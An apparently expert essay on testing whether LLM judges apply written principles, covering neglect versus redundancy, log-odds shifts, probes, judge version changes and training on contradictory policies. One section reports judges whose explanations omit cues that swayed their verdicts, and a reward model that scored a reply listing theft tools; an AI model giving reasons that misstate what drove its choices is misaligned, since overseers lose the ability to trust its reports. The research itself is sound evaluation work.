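If the violence principle is in the prompt and the judge still prefers the petrol-bomb scene with the usable recipe, that counts as neglect. The term describes only the verdict, which a judge can reach in several ways.

The judge may have misread the principle, perhaps as being about how violent a scene is, which is much the same in both. It may have treated the principle as inapplicable because a thriller doesn't help anyone commit violence. It may have counted the principle in favour of the scene without the recipe, but given more weight to the livelier writing in the other. Or it may have ignored the principle.

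Agreement cases leave a different gap, because a redundant principle may still contribute to a verdict that it doesn't change.

### Two questions instead of one

The simplest way to separate the explanations for neglect is to ask the judge two questions about the same pair of answers. One is which answer better follows the principle, with "it doesn't apply" allowed as a reply. The other is which answer is better overall, given the principle. The researcher should ask them in separate conversations, since a judge that has just picked one answer may stick to it.

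| Which follows the principle better? | Which is better overall? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scene without the recipe | Scene with the recipe | Outweighed, or not consulted |
| The principle doesn't apply | Scene with the recipe | Thought inapplicable |
| Scene with the recipe | Scene with the recipe | Misread |

The judge that followed the brevity principle on 15% of 200 divergence cases kept its default on the other 170. Suppose that, when asked which answer in each of those 170 cases better follows "choose the shorter answer", it picks the shorter one on 150, picks the longer one on 15, and says on 5 that the principle doesn't apply. Misreading the principle would then explain about 9% of the cases where the judge kept its default, and the principle not applying would explain about 3%. In the other 150, the judge could apply the principle when asked to but didn't use it to decide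 the verdict.

The first question draws the judge's attention to the principle, so it can't show that the judge applied the principle while reaching its overall verdict. "Not consulted" therefore has to stay in the table.

A judge's overall preference may also affect its answer about the principle. Psychologists call this a *halo effect* in human raters, whose good opinion of one quality raises their marks for others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges consider one criterion at a time for this reason. Language models may be no more prone to the effect than people. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters when all were measured on the same essays in the same way. Before the comparison was matched like this, the judges had seemed to show a stronger effect than some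 human raters.

Agreement cases, where the answer the judge prefers is also the one that follows the principle, help to distinguish halo from misreading. A judge that misreads the principle should name the wrong answer on both agreement and divergence cases. With halo, the judge's preference leaks into its reply, so it will be right on agreement cases and wrong mainly on divergence cases.

### Reading a principle and weighing it

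Clifford and colleagues extracted principles from people's choices and gave them to models in two kinds of prompt. One asks which of two texts better follows each listed principle, with "None" for a principle that can't apply to either. The other gives a judge the whole list and asks which response is better overall. With the same principles in both, the judge's overall choice matched the majority vote of the answers for each principle on only 73% of comparisons.

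The other 27% could come from weighing the principles differently, from reading them differently or from preferences the judge brought with it. The researchers also tried a rule that follows only the most accurate principle that applies, instead of counting all of them. It agreed with the majority vote 83% of the time. Both rules use the same replies about individual principles, so weighing alone explains the 17% on which they differ.

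Clifford and colleagues then rewrote weak principles using examples where they had failed. Many of the new versions include exceptions, as in preferring specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity". These exceptions write down decisions that the judge would otherwise have made itself. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78%, though the averages before and after the rewrite are each uncertain by about 4 points.

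Two models agreed only about 73% of the time on which answer a principle favoured, and one model agreed with itself 81% of the time. A single reply that names the wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model misread the principle. The researcher should repeat the question several times before concluding that it did.

Two models agreed 83% of the time on whether a principle applied, and one model agreed with itself 87% of the time. These figures overstate consistency because the extracted principles applied to only about 17% of test comparisons on average, and two models that each said "applies" at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives the same warning about raw agreement when one reply is much more common than the other. Clifford and colleagues also told the models to be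 decisive and to use "None" only if a rule truly couldn't apply, so their prompt probably hides some uncertainty about whether rules applied.

A much larger study, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that judges often agree on the qualities of two answers but weigh those qualities differently. It had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of answers about exercising at home, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. But all 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reply rated the first more insightful.

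The 86% excludes two judges with a severe position bias, as well as comparisons on which either judge changed its reply when the answers swapped places. Including those two judges lowers it to 84%. Pairs of judges that chose different winners agreed 92% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate. So if a judge keeps its default against a principle about harm, it seems more likely that it gave other considerations more weight than that it failed to see which answer was more harmful. If the principle is about accuracy, the judge may well have been wrong about which answer was more accurate.

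Cao and colleagues also kept each judge's attribute comparisons but refitted the weight of each attribute to labels from each dataset. Average agreement with the labels on new cases rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. So at least some of the judges' original errors came from how they weighed the attributes. A rubric that only names its criteria doesn't correct this, because the judge still decides how much each one matters.

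### Listing the evidence and ruling against it

Fact-checking is a stricter test, because the instructions can say exactly what to do with mixed evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges a claim with its evidence and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, and not enough evidence. On 150 claims the dataset labels as conflicting, four recent judges chose "supported" or "refuted" 21% to 48% of the time.

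The judges had clear instructions. The prompt described four situations that call for "conflicting", ruled out reducing such a case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts, the judges picked one side on 59% to 64% of these claims. The instructions therefore had a considerable effect but still failed on many claims.

To find out whether the judges had missed the conflict, Xu asked each of them again, in a fresh conversation that didn't mention a verdict, whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each. Xu had decided beforehand to count the test for a judge only if the judge found a conflict in at least 70% of the claims it had labelled conflicting and in fewer than half of the one-sided claims it had got right.

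GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met these conditions. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. Misreading could still explain the remaining third or so of their errors. The test is inconclusive for the other two judges, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, because they often failed to report a conflict even on claims they had labelled conflicting.

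Xu also had the judges list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. This reduced the errors for three of the four judges. But where a judge still took a side on a conflicting claim, its own list often contained evidence for the other side:

| Judge | Verdicts given against evidence it had listed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27 of 58 |
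| Mistral Small 4 | 13 of 37 |

There were typically two opposing items, so these weren't stray remarks. The judges had read the evidence, but something else decided the verdict in these cases.

It is less certain that these verdicts were wrong. The instructions require "conflicting" only when the opposing evidence is material, so a sensible person can list two weak objections to a claim and still call it supported. The dataset's creators report good agreement between annotators overall but give no separate figure for the "conflicting" label. Xu began an independent check of those labels but didn't finish it. Some of the verdicts may therefore reflect a reasonable view that the opposing evidence wasn't material, in which case the rule about conflicts didn't apply.

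### Movement without a flip

A principle can influence a judge without changing its verdict. Suppose that, with the barking dog, the judge gives the noise complaint (answer A) a probability of 0.90 when there is no principle and 0.97 when the violence principle is in the prompt. It returns A both times. But the odds on A have risen from 9 to 1 to about 32 to 1. Researchers often express this as log-odds, using the natural logarithm:

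log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A rise in probability from 0.90 to 0.97 moves the log-odds from 2.20 to 3.48, a shift of 1.28. The same 7-percentage-point rise in the middle of the scale, from 0.50 to 0.57, shifts the log-odds by only 0.28.

A verdict flips when the log-odds cross zero, so whether a shift causes a flip depends on where the judge started. If the violence principle added 1.28 to the log-odds of the required answer in every case, it would change the verdict only where that answer started with a probability between 22% and 50%. An answer that started at 5% would rise to 16%, which isn't enough to change the verdict. Someone counting flips would then classify that case as neglect and the barking dog case as redundancy, although the principle shifted the log-odds equally in both. A real principle's effect may vary between cases, but flips alone can't show whether it does.

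The same measure helps explain divergence cases. If the principle moves the judge from 5% to 16%, the judge has taken some account of it but probably found that other considerations outweighed it. If the percentage doesn't change, the judge more likely missed the principle or thought it didn't apply.

A researcher can read the probability at the point where the verdict appears, as Bai and colleagues did for their training labels. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) counts every token that would express a verdict, such as "yes" with and without a capital letter, and describes the bare verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of this probability.

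The method fails if the judge doesn't begin its reply with a verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges began with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs, while two other small judges did so on fewer than 3%. On those pairs, verdicts read from the first token changed with the order of the answers 90% of the time, compared with 48% when the judge was allowed to finish its reply. The problem distorted measurements of position bias far more than measurements of accuracy, so someone checking only accuracy could miss it. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge begins with its verdict, which can be measured without labels.

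Judges that reason before answering pose a different problem, because the probability of the verdict word can be close to 1 even when the verdict is wrong. Xu examined the verdict word in 279 replies from one such judge and never found a probability below 0.99998. In all 57 cases where the judge had wrongly taken a side, "conflicting" was not among the 20 likeliest tokens. The judge had already reached its conclusion in its written reasoning, and the final word only copied it.

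For these judges, the researcher has to run the whole prompt many times and count the verdicts. An 80% chance of distinguishing 0.90 from 0.97 at the usual significance level would take about 190 runs with the principle and 190 without it. Running each pair of answers that many times is more practical for a few carefully chosen pairs than for a large set.

### What a shift can and can't show

Any added sentence may move the probabilities, so this test needs a placebo, just as the verdict tests do. Suppose the irrelevant principle about the rules of chess raises the noise complaint's probability from 0.90 to 0.95, which brings its log-odds to 2.94. Then only 0.53 of the original 1.28 shift is due to the violence principle. Without the placebo, the researcher would overestimate the principle's effect by a factor of more than two.

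In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used similar controls to measure how far irrelevant cues moved the probabilities from *typed decision models*. These models return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One control was a neutral note identifying an answer with a software engineer, which shows the effect of adding any note at all. The researchers also sent each original prompt twice to find the *noise floor*, the average amount a probability changes on an exact repeat.

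A mean shift smaller than the noise floor can still be real. Lukassen and colleagues average the shifts with their signs, so random movements up and down cancel out, but they calculate the noise floor from the absolute size of the movements between repeated runs, where nothing cancels. Over several hundred cases, a consistent shift of 0.01 could be detectable even if individual probabilities typically vary by 0.02 from run to run. It would be better to test the mean shift with the permutation test they use for changed verdicts, which shuffles the labels of the perturbed and repeated runs within each case.

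A lack of movement is hard to interpret when the judge is already almost certain. If the probability of A in the noise complaint starts at 0.999, a log-odds shift of 1.28 raises it only to 0.9997, and a researcher who counts verdicts would see A almost every time in both conditions. Log-odds make changes near certainty easier to see, but they also magnify tiny numerical differences between runs. The verdict may also be overdetermined, so a principle that adds nothing to such a strong default might still have been enough to produce the verdict if the default were absent.

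The researcher can fix this by testing agreement cases on which the judge is less sure. For example, the researcher could replace the baseball bat with a vaguely threatening note, so that the default preference for the noise complaint falls to perhaps 0.70. The principle still requires the same verdict, but it could now raise the probability noticeably. If the probability stays at 0.70 with both the principle and the placebo, that is much stronger evidence that the judge ignores the principle.

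A clear shift shows that the principle influenced the judge, but the judge may still have misunderstood it. The violence principle could raise the probability of the noise complaint because the judge recognises that filing one hurts nobody, or because the word "violence" makes it favour whichever answer sounds more official. Superficial features do affect a judge's probabilities. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

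The tests for meaning and wording therefore apply to shifts in the log-odds as well as flipped verdicts. A reworded principle should move the log-odds by about the same amount as the original, and a reversed one should move them the other way. The violence principle shouldn't move them more than the placebo does in the boiled egg case, where it doesn't apply. These checks are especially useful for a redundant principle because they work even when no verdict changes.

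### Can we believe the judge's reasons?

Many judges explain their verdicts, so one possible check is whether the explanation mentions the principle. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such explanations reflect what influenced the verdict, using irrelevant labels instead of principles. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. A sentence after each pair labelled the texts with invented facts, such as that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the judges again.

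Their *verdict shift rate* is the change in how often the first text wins when the labels swap. Their *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of explanations that mention the label. Here are some of the results:

| Label | Texts | Judge | Verdict shift (points) | Explanations mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | Creative | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| New or old | Factual | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
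| New or old | Factual | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Creative | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | Factual | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46% |
| Black or white author | Factual | Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 25% |

An AI judge's explanations can misrepresent what influenced its choices. Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on the supposed date, but its explanations never mentioned this. Nearly half of Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity, although ethnicity had almost no net effect on which text it chose.

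The comparison is a little weaker because the shift and the acknowledgment rate aren't matched case by case. The shift is a net figure, so equal numbers of changes in opposite directions would give zero, and some of the mentions of ethnicity may have accompanied real changes. The acknowledgment rate covers every explanation, including those for verdicts that the label never affected. If a label changed 30 verdicts in 100, accurate explanations might mention it only about 30 times. But this can't account for a judge never mentioning a label that shifted its choices by 71 points.

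These judges are also fairly old, and they were tested on labels rather than principles. The prompt asked for the better text and a brief reason, so a judge had no legitimate use for the author's age or education and every reason not to mention them. A judge is supposed to use a written principle, so it may tend to make the opposite mistake and cite the principle for a verdict it would have given anyway. Qwen's mentions of ethnicity show that a judge can bring up part of the prompt without being much affected by it.

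Explanations can also change while the verdict stays the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* measured this in five small open models by changing the labels on two summaries and comparing the judges' explanations before and after. The average distance between the explanations was 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 means identical and 0.5 would normally mean unrelated. Distances that large are hard to believe for two comments on the same pair of summaries, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so I wouldn't rely much on the size of the effect.

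A judge's stated reason is more useful as a hypothesis to test. If the judge says the violence principle doesn't apply to fiction, the researcher can add "including in fiction" to the principle and run the case again. If the judge now picks the scene without the recipe, its explanation was probably right. If it keeps its verdict and gives a different reason, the first reason probably had little to do with the decision. As a control, the researcher should also run the case with an equally long but irrelevant phrase added instead.

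When a judge openly rejects a principle, that is probably more informative than when it cites the principle approvingly. For example, GPT-4o openly rejected absurd answer keys, contrary to its instructions, and its subsequent verdicts were consistent with that rejection. A judge could write "in line with the principle" whether or not the principle had any effect.

### Looking inside the judge

If a model's weights are available, researchers can study what happens inside it before it gives a verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this with 64 open-weight models in *Opening LLM Judges*. They distinguish three easily confused claims: that a researcher can decode some information from the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer), that those activations influence the verdict, and that the judge used that information to decide. They establish the first two claims and leave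 the third open.

For decoding, the researchers used a benchmark in which the answer that looks better on the surface is deliberately the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 46% of the time. A small classifier, or *probe*, trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 85% of the time. This comparison overstates the probe's advantage, since always picking the shorter answer would score 80% on this benchmark. But after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, a probe scored 69%, compared with 51% when they trained it on shuffled labels. The judges' activations apparently contained information about the better answer that their verdicts didn't reflect.

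To test whether activations influence the verdict, the researchers copied them from one run into another on 41 judges. Copying could change the verdict from a little over halfway through the layers, well before researchers could read it directly from the activations. How early the verdict could change was almost unrelated to how much a judge gained from the probe (a correlation of 0.06), so decoding a verdict from activations doesn't show that they influence it. The probe also gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored single answers against a rubric, the format closest to applying a written principle.

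*Will the Judge Flip?* has a similar limit. Its probes predict from a judge's activations whether the verdict will change when the answers swap places, but the paper states that finding this predictive signal doesn't show that the judge uses it to reach its verdict.

Both studies' methods could be adapted to measure the effect of a written principle, though neither study set out to do so. A researcher could train a probe to predict, from the judge's activations, which answer the principle requires. If the probe succeeded on cases where the judge kept its default answer, misreading would be a less likely explanation. This test also avoids asking the judge an extra question, which would draw its attention to the principle.

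The probe would need a strict control, because a judge's activations probably contain the length of each answer whatever the prompt asks for. A probe could therefore learn to identify the shorter answer even if the judge had ignored the brevity principle. The researcher could mix runs that use "choose the shorter answer" with runs that use "choose the longer answer", and require the probe to identify the answer that fits the given principle in both. Length alone would then not be enough, because the right answer would also depend on which principle the judge had received.

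To test whether a principle influences the verdict, the researcher could run the judge with the principle reversed and copy the activations at the principle's words into a run with the original. Doing this at the first layer is equivalent to editing the prompt, so it adds nothing to an ordinary reversal test. Repeating it at later layers would show how far into the computation those words still affect the verdict. If the judge already agrees with the principle, the researcher would first have to weaken the judge's default behavior, as in the experiment that suppressed small models' refusals, and then check that this hadn't damaged its ability to read the principle.

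## What should be done once the cause is known?

Suppose the developer in the running example now knows why neither principle changed many verdicts. The judge already agrees with the violence principle on nearly all ordinary pairs, and it ignores the brevity principle. Rewriting the violence principle would achieve little, because there are few verdicts to correct. Deleting the brevity principle would also change few verdicts, but it would mean giving up on what its writers asked for. So the developer has to decide whether the violence principle is worth keeping in the prompt, and how to get the judge to apply the brevity principle.

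### Reasons to keep a redundant principle

A principle that rarely changes a verdict can still change many verdicts in a large dataset. In the invented results for the violence principle, the default was wrong on 4% of ordinary pairs, and adding the principle raised the share of required verdicts on built cases from 5% to 88%, a gain of 83 points. If the principle works as well on ordinary divergence cases, it corrects about 0.04 × 0.83, or 3.3%, of all verdicts. Anthropic's 2022 experiment used 182,831 AI labels, and 3.3% of those would be about 6,000. Some of these may be among the most important cases, like the petrol-bomb recipe.

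The other reason is that a default is specific to one judge, and developers often replace judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured the effect of changing only the judge's version. They used 348 machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions, with human reviewers' scores and a record of verified flaws. For each of three families of open models, an older and a newer version scored the same proposals with the same rubric. Zhang and Yang fixed the analysis before collecting the scores, and they ran each version twice to see how much the ranking changed without an update.

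The table shows results for the proposals outside a small check set. The shift in average score is in standard deviations (SD). The third column is the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed with the new version, and the fourth is how much this share exceeded the share that changed on a repeat run.

| Update | Average score | Top 30% changed | Beyond repeat runs | Pairs with tied scores |
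|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 35 points | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points | 86% |

Mistral has the most striking figure in the third column, but most of that change would apparently have happened on a repeat run anyway. Its main problem is that the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, while still writing specific comments about each one. Gemma's average hardly changed, so a developer who compared only the averages would have missed that it became 0.80 SD stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated highest.

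Zhang and Yang never ran the judges without a rubric, so they didn't measure redundancy itself. Two versions of a judge can disagree under the same rubric because their defaults differ or because they use the rubric differently, and the scores don't show which. Either way, D and U measured on the old version may be wrong for the new one. Suppose a developer deletes the violence principle because the judge's default is wrong on only 4% of pairs, and then switches to a judge whose default is wrong on 20%. Without the principle, the new judge gets all of that 20% wrong. If the principle had stayed in the prompt and the new judge followed it on 88% of divergence cases, it would get only 2.4% of all pairs wrong.

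To catch such changes, Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before a new version is used. The first test is for scores bunched on one value, the second for changes in ranking larger than those between repeat runs, and the last for a shift in the average. The equivalent for a principle is to rerun its divergence and agreement cases, along with a sample of ordinary pairs. The ordinary pairs are needed because a constructed set can exaggerate a change. Gemma's shift was 0.30 SD on the check set, nearly three times its shift on the other proposals.

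### Reasons to drop it

Each principle lengthens the prompt and may affect how the judge applies the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested judges that check an answer against a list of criteria, either with a separate call for each criterion or with all of them in one call. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same set of verdicts both ways in only 36% of conversations.

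That sounds worse than it is, because about 89% of the individual verdicts matched. If the changes were independent, a conversation with ten criteria would have only about a 30% chance of matching on all of them. Still, roughly one verdict in nine changed, compared with at most about one in fifty when the same call was repeated. The comparison goes from one criterion to as many as ten, so it doesn't show the effect of adding a single principle. Those judges also gave a verdict on each criterion, while a judge with a constitution usually makes one overall choice.

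Asking about each criterion separately avoids the interference, and *RubricEval* (2026) found it more accurate than judging a whole checklist at once. But it requires one call per criterion. With a constitution of 75 principles and both orders of the answers, one comparison would take 150 calls, so having fewer principles would save many calls.

A much shorter constitution can also work about as well in training. *C3AI* (2025) compared two small models, one trained with 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and the other with 15 of them. The model trained with 15 was better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), scoring 0.679 against 0.580. It was less overcautious (0.390 against 0.420, where lower is better) but slightly worse on requests for misuse (0.688 against 0.700).

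But the principles removed there were redundant in another sense, because they overlapped. The method detected overlap partly by checking whether a judge's choices under two principles were correlated. A judge that ignored two different principles would make its default choices under both, so the principles would look like duplicates. A developer who prunes a constitution this way could therefore delete principles because the judge ignores them. Comparing the judge's choices with its default choices before deleting anything would reveal the mistake.

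If a principle is redundant, the developer can remove it from the judge's prompt and keep it in the published constitution, as long as its test cases are rerun whenever the judge or the prompt changes. Testing the other principles before and after the removal can also show whether the judge applies them better without it. If uptake of the brevity principle rises after the violence principle is removed, that is a much stronger reason for the removal than a shorter prompt.

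### Rewriting a neglected principle

If the judge ignores the principle, rewording it is the easiest remedy, and it makes most sense when the judge has misread the principle. Telling the judge to follow the principle strictly is unreliable, since this improved one of Uyar's two judges and made the other worse. A more careful approach is to find the unclear parts of a rubric and clarify only those.

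Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried this with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They split each rubric into clauses and had the judges apply every clause to some development examples. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric. No human ratings influenced the edits.

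The results below are for a set of news summaries. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Agreement with experts is the rank correlation between the judges' average score and the experts' average.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
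| Random other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses led to clearly higher agreement among the judges, but not between the judges and the experts. Random edits led to slightly higher agreement with the experts than the rewrites did, though the difference could be chance. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' criteria. The medical test was weak because the edited clauses applied to only 15% of its items.

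Redundancy doesn't easily explain the flat result on the summaries. The judges' correlation with the experts was only 0.50, so there seem to have been many disagreements left to correct, although some of those must be noise in the experts' ratings. Han and Kim suggest that a model editing an unclear clause has no information about which reading the experts intended. Its edit may lead all the judges to adopt the same wrong reading.

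Using judges' own output to rewrite a principle they neglect can also pull the wording towards what the judges already do. In this procedure, the editing model saw the judges' reasons, and where possible the procedure also attached examples that all five judges had passed or failed. Both could have this effect. Suppose a developer keeps rewording "choose the shorter answer" until the judge's verdicts match it, and ends up with "choose the answer that is concise without leaving out useful detail". A judge that prefers fuller answers can keep choosing them, and the neglect has disappeared only because the principle now matches the judge's default.

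When a developer rewords a principle, people should decide the required verdicts from the original principle and keep them fixed throughout. The developer should also test the final wording on new divergence cases, since the best of twenty wordings will have done well partly by luck on the cases used to pick it.

### Training on contradictory examples

If a judge understands a principle but still keeps its default, training may work better than new wording. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that reads a content policy and a post, then returns 1 if the post falls under the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The training method, *Contradictory Example Training*, pairs the same post with policies that require opposite labels. The work comes from Stanford and Zentropi, a company that sells tools of this kind and so has an interest in the results.

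The training data took several steps to build:

1. The team wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven subjects, such as hate speech or drug sales. Each policy has a definition, a list of what violates it, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.
2. A language model reworded the policy as heavily as it could without changing the meaning. An automated labelling tool based on GPT-4 then labelled the same posts under both wordings.
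3. People reviewed the posts on which the two sets of labels differed, corrected the labels and revised the policy. They repeated this until the two wordings gave nearly the same labels (an F1 score above 0.9).
4. The team wrote four variants of each policy, from very permissive to very strict, and put them through the same process. For some subjects they also made small edits, such as removing one group from the list of those protected from hate speech, and left the rest of the text alone.
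5. They relabelled the same posts under every variant and trained the model on the resulting combinations of policy, post and label.

Suppose a post says that people from a certain country are all terrible drivers. A broad policy against demeaning generalisations prohibits it, and a narrow policy against threats allows it. A model that ignores the policy gives the same label both times, so it gets one wrong. Across many such pairs it can't do better than 50%, however good its own sense of what is offensive.

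This works only for posts whose label differs between policies. Nearly every hate-speech policy prohibits a call to murder members of a minority, so a model can label that correctly without reading the policy. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as comparing how strict a policy sounds overall with how nasty the post is. The small edits in step 4 help prevent this, because removing one group from a policy's list hardly changes its tone but reverses the label on some posts about that group.

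### Does the test contain divergence cases?

High accuracy after training may again reflect redundancy, if the model would already give most of the right labels by default. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged posts that violate the policy with the share of violating posts that the model flags. LlamaGuard3 and ShieldGemma are safety models with fixed categories of harm, so their scores roughly show how well a model can do without adapting to the policy.

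| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | LlamaGuard3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (team's own test) | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech (Ethos, an outside test) | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | – | 52% |

On Ethos, the models with fixed categories scored within 2 points of CoPE. The test evidently contains few cases where the policy requires a different verdict from a safety model's usual one, so CoPE's 84% is weak evidence that it reads policies. The team takes the result as a sign that CoPE generalises to unfamiliar policies, but it is just as consistent with CoPE giving mostly the same verdicts without the policy.

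The team's own tests are more informative because they use posts and policy variants held back from training. The variants contradict each other, so some of the cases must be divergence cases for any model with a fixed view. The 17-point gap between CoPE and LlamaGuard3 on hate speech is consistent with this. But the scores pool all the variants on a subject, so they don't show how often CoPE changes its label correctly when the policy changes. The team also chose the held-back variants at random, so a test policy may differ from a training policy by only one protected group. And people reviewed only the posts that received different labels under the two wordings. If the labelling tool followed its own default under both, its mistake could have entered the answer key without review.

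Pooled F1 can be misleading. Song and colleagues tested image models on policies that reverse the correct verdict and found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged an F1 of 61% but scored only 2.4 out of 100 on the reversals. Their test has many divergence cases because 262 of its 265 images are safe under some policies and unsafe under others.

They also trained models on such pairs. The training rewards correct labels and penalises the model unless its score for "unsafe" is higher, by a set margin, under the policy that blocks an image than under the one that allows it. This raised the reversal score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 4.8 to 72.1, compared with 50.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. The model still scored 70.4 on policies unlike those in training. A smaller version fell from 79.0 on familiar kinds of policy to 50.5 on new ones, so it had partly learned the training policies themselves and not just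 how to follow a policy.

*SingGuard* (2026) uses similar training and also varies how the rules appear, from full text to bare titles, so that the model can't rely on their order or length. Training on policies doesn't always work, though, as Li and colleagues found with DynaGuard.

### Training a reward model on 150 principles

Content policies cover a narrow range of subjects. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on principles closer to those in a constitution. They wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers, trained on 150 and tested on the other 50.

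For each principle and request, several language models wrote answers meant to follow the principle. Four strong models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how well they followed it, and an algorithm combined the scores into a ranking that at least three of the four mostly supported. For the test, two people checked each ranking, and the team kept only those that both considered valid. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of answers.

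The reward model started as Qwen3-8B. During training it produced many evaluations of the same answers, each with reasoning, scores and a ranking, and reinforcement learning favoured those closest to the combined ranking. Putting a very good answer below a very bad one cost more than swapping two similar answers. On the 50 new principles, it ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly:

| Model | Pairs in the right order |
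|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| Same training, no principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Same data, trained by imitation | 62.3% |

The version without principles lets us estimate how many divergence cases the test contains. It was wrong on 32.6% of pairs, so D is roughly 0.33. With principles, the error rate was 18.1%. If we treat the first model as the default, the principles corrected at least 14.5 of every 32.6 wrong verdicts, or about 44%. The estimate is rough because the two models were trained separately and some of the errors must come from pairs that are hard to rank under any principle. But it shows that the test has plenty of divergence cases and that redundancy doesn't fully explain the model's accuracy. A separate score for the divergence cases would be much more useful than the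 overall accuracy of 81.9%.

The answer key is a weaker point. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were two of the four models that produced it, which probably inflates their results, and Yu and colleagues trained their own model on labels made the same way. If all four labelling models share a default that conflicts with a principle, a model with the same default will be marked correct for following that default. The human check reduces this risk, but the checkers approved or rejected a ranking they were shown instead of making their own.

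Even this model's performance depends on how well a principle is written. On pairs where one answer is correct but short and the other is wrong but long, it chose the correct one 82.5% of the time when told to consider only correctness, but did much worse when told to give length and correctness equal weight. An instruction to weigh the two equally doesn't clearly favour either answer, though the team treats the lower figure as poor performance. The team also found that listing several goals without ranking them could work less well than a vague request for good answers. So if a judge understands a principle but lets other qualities outweigh it, whoever writes the principle should specify what it takes priority over.

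### When more obedience is the wrong remedy

A judge that follows any principle will also follow bad ones. In one published RewardAnything example, a user asks how to steal a PlayStation, and the principle calls for gentle teasing. The reward model gave a plain refusal 1 out of 5 because it wasn't playful, and gave an answer that opened with a joke and then listed tools for the theft 2 out of 5. Its final ranking contradicted these scores by putting the refusal higher. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge the same problem on a larger scale, since a model that enforces any policy it is given could help a government censor its critics.

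Before training a judge to stop resisting a principle, a developer should check whether the resistance is useful. It isn't useful for the brevity principle, but it is for a principle that rewards help with violence, which the developer should change instead. A developer who wants a judge to follow rules about style but keep its limits on harm could include some harmful principles in the training data, with labels that don't follow them, and test the judge separately on style principles and harmful ones.

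Switching to a different judge is sometimes easier. GPT-5 lost only a few points when Lee and colleagues swapped the reference answers, while several older models lost dozens, so a newer model may apply a neglected principle without special training. The developer would then have to measure D and U again for every principle, including the redundant ones.

A program can apply the brevity principle without a judge by counting the words in each answer and never preferring the longer one. Few principles are this simple. Han and Kim planned to hand suitable clauses to four small programs, which checked for things like repeated phrases and cut-off endings, but their editing model matched none of the 75 clauses to a program.
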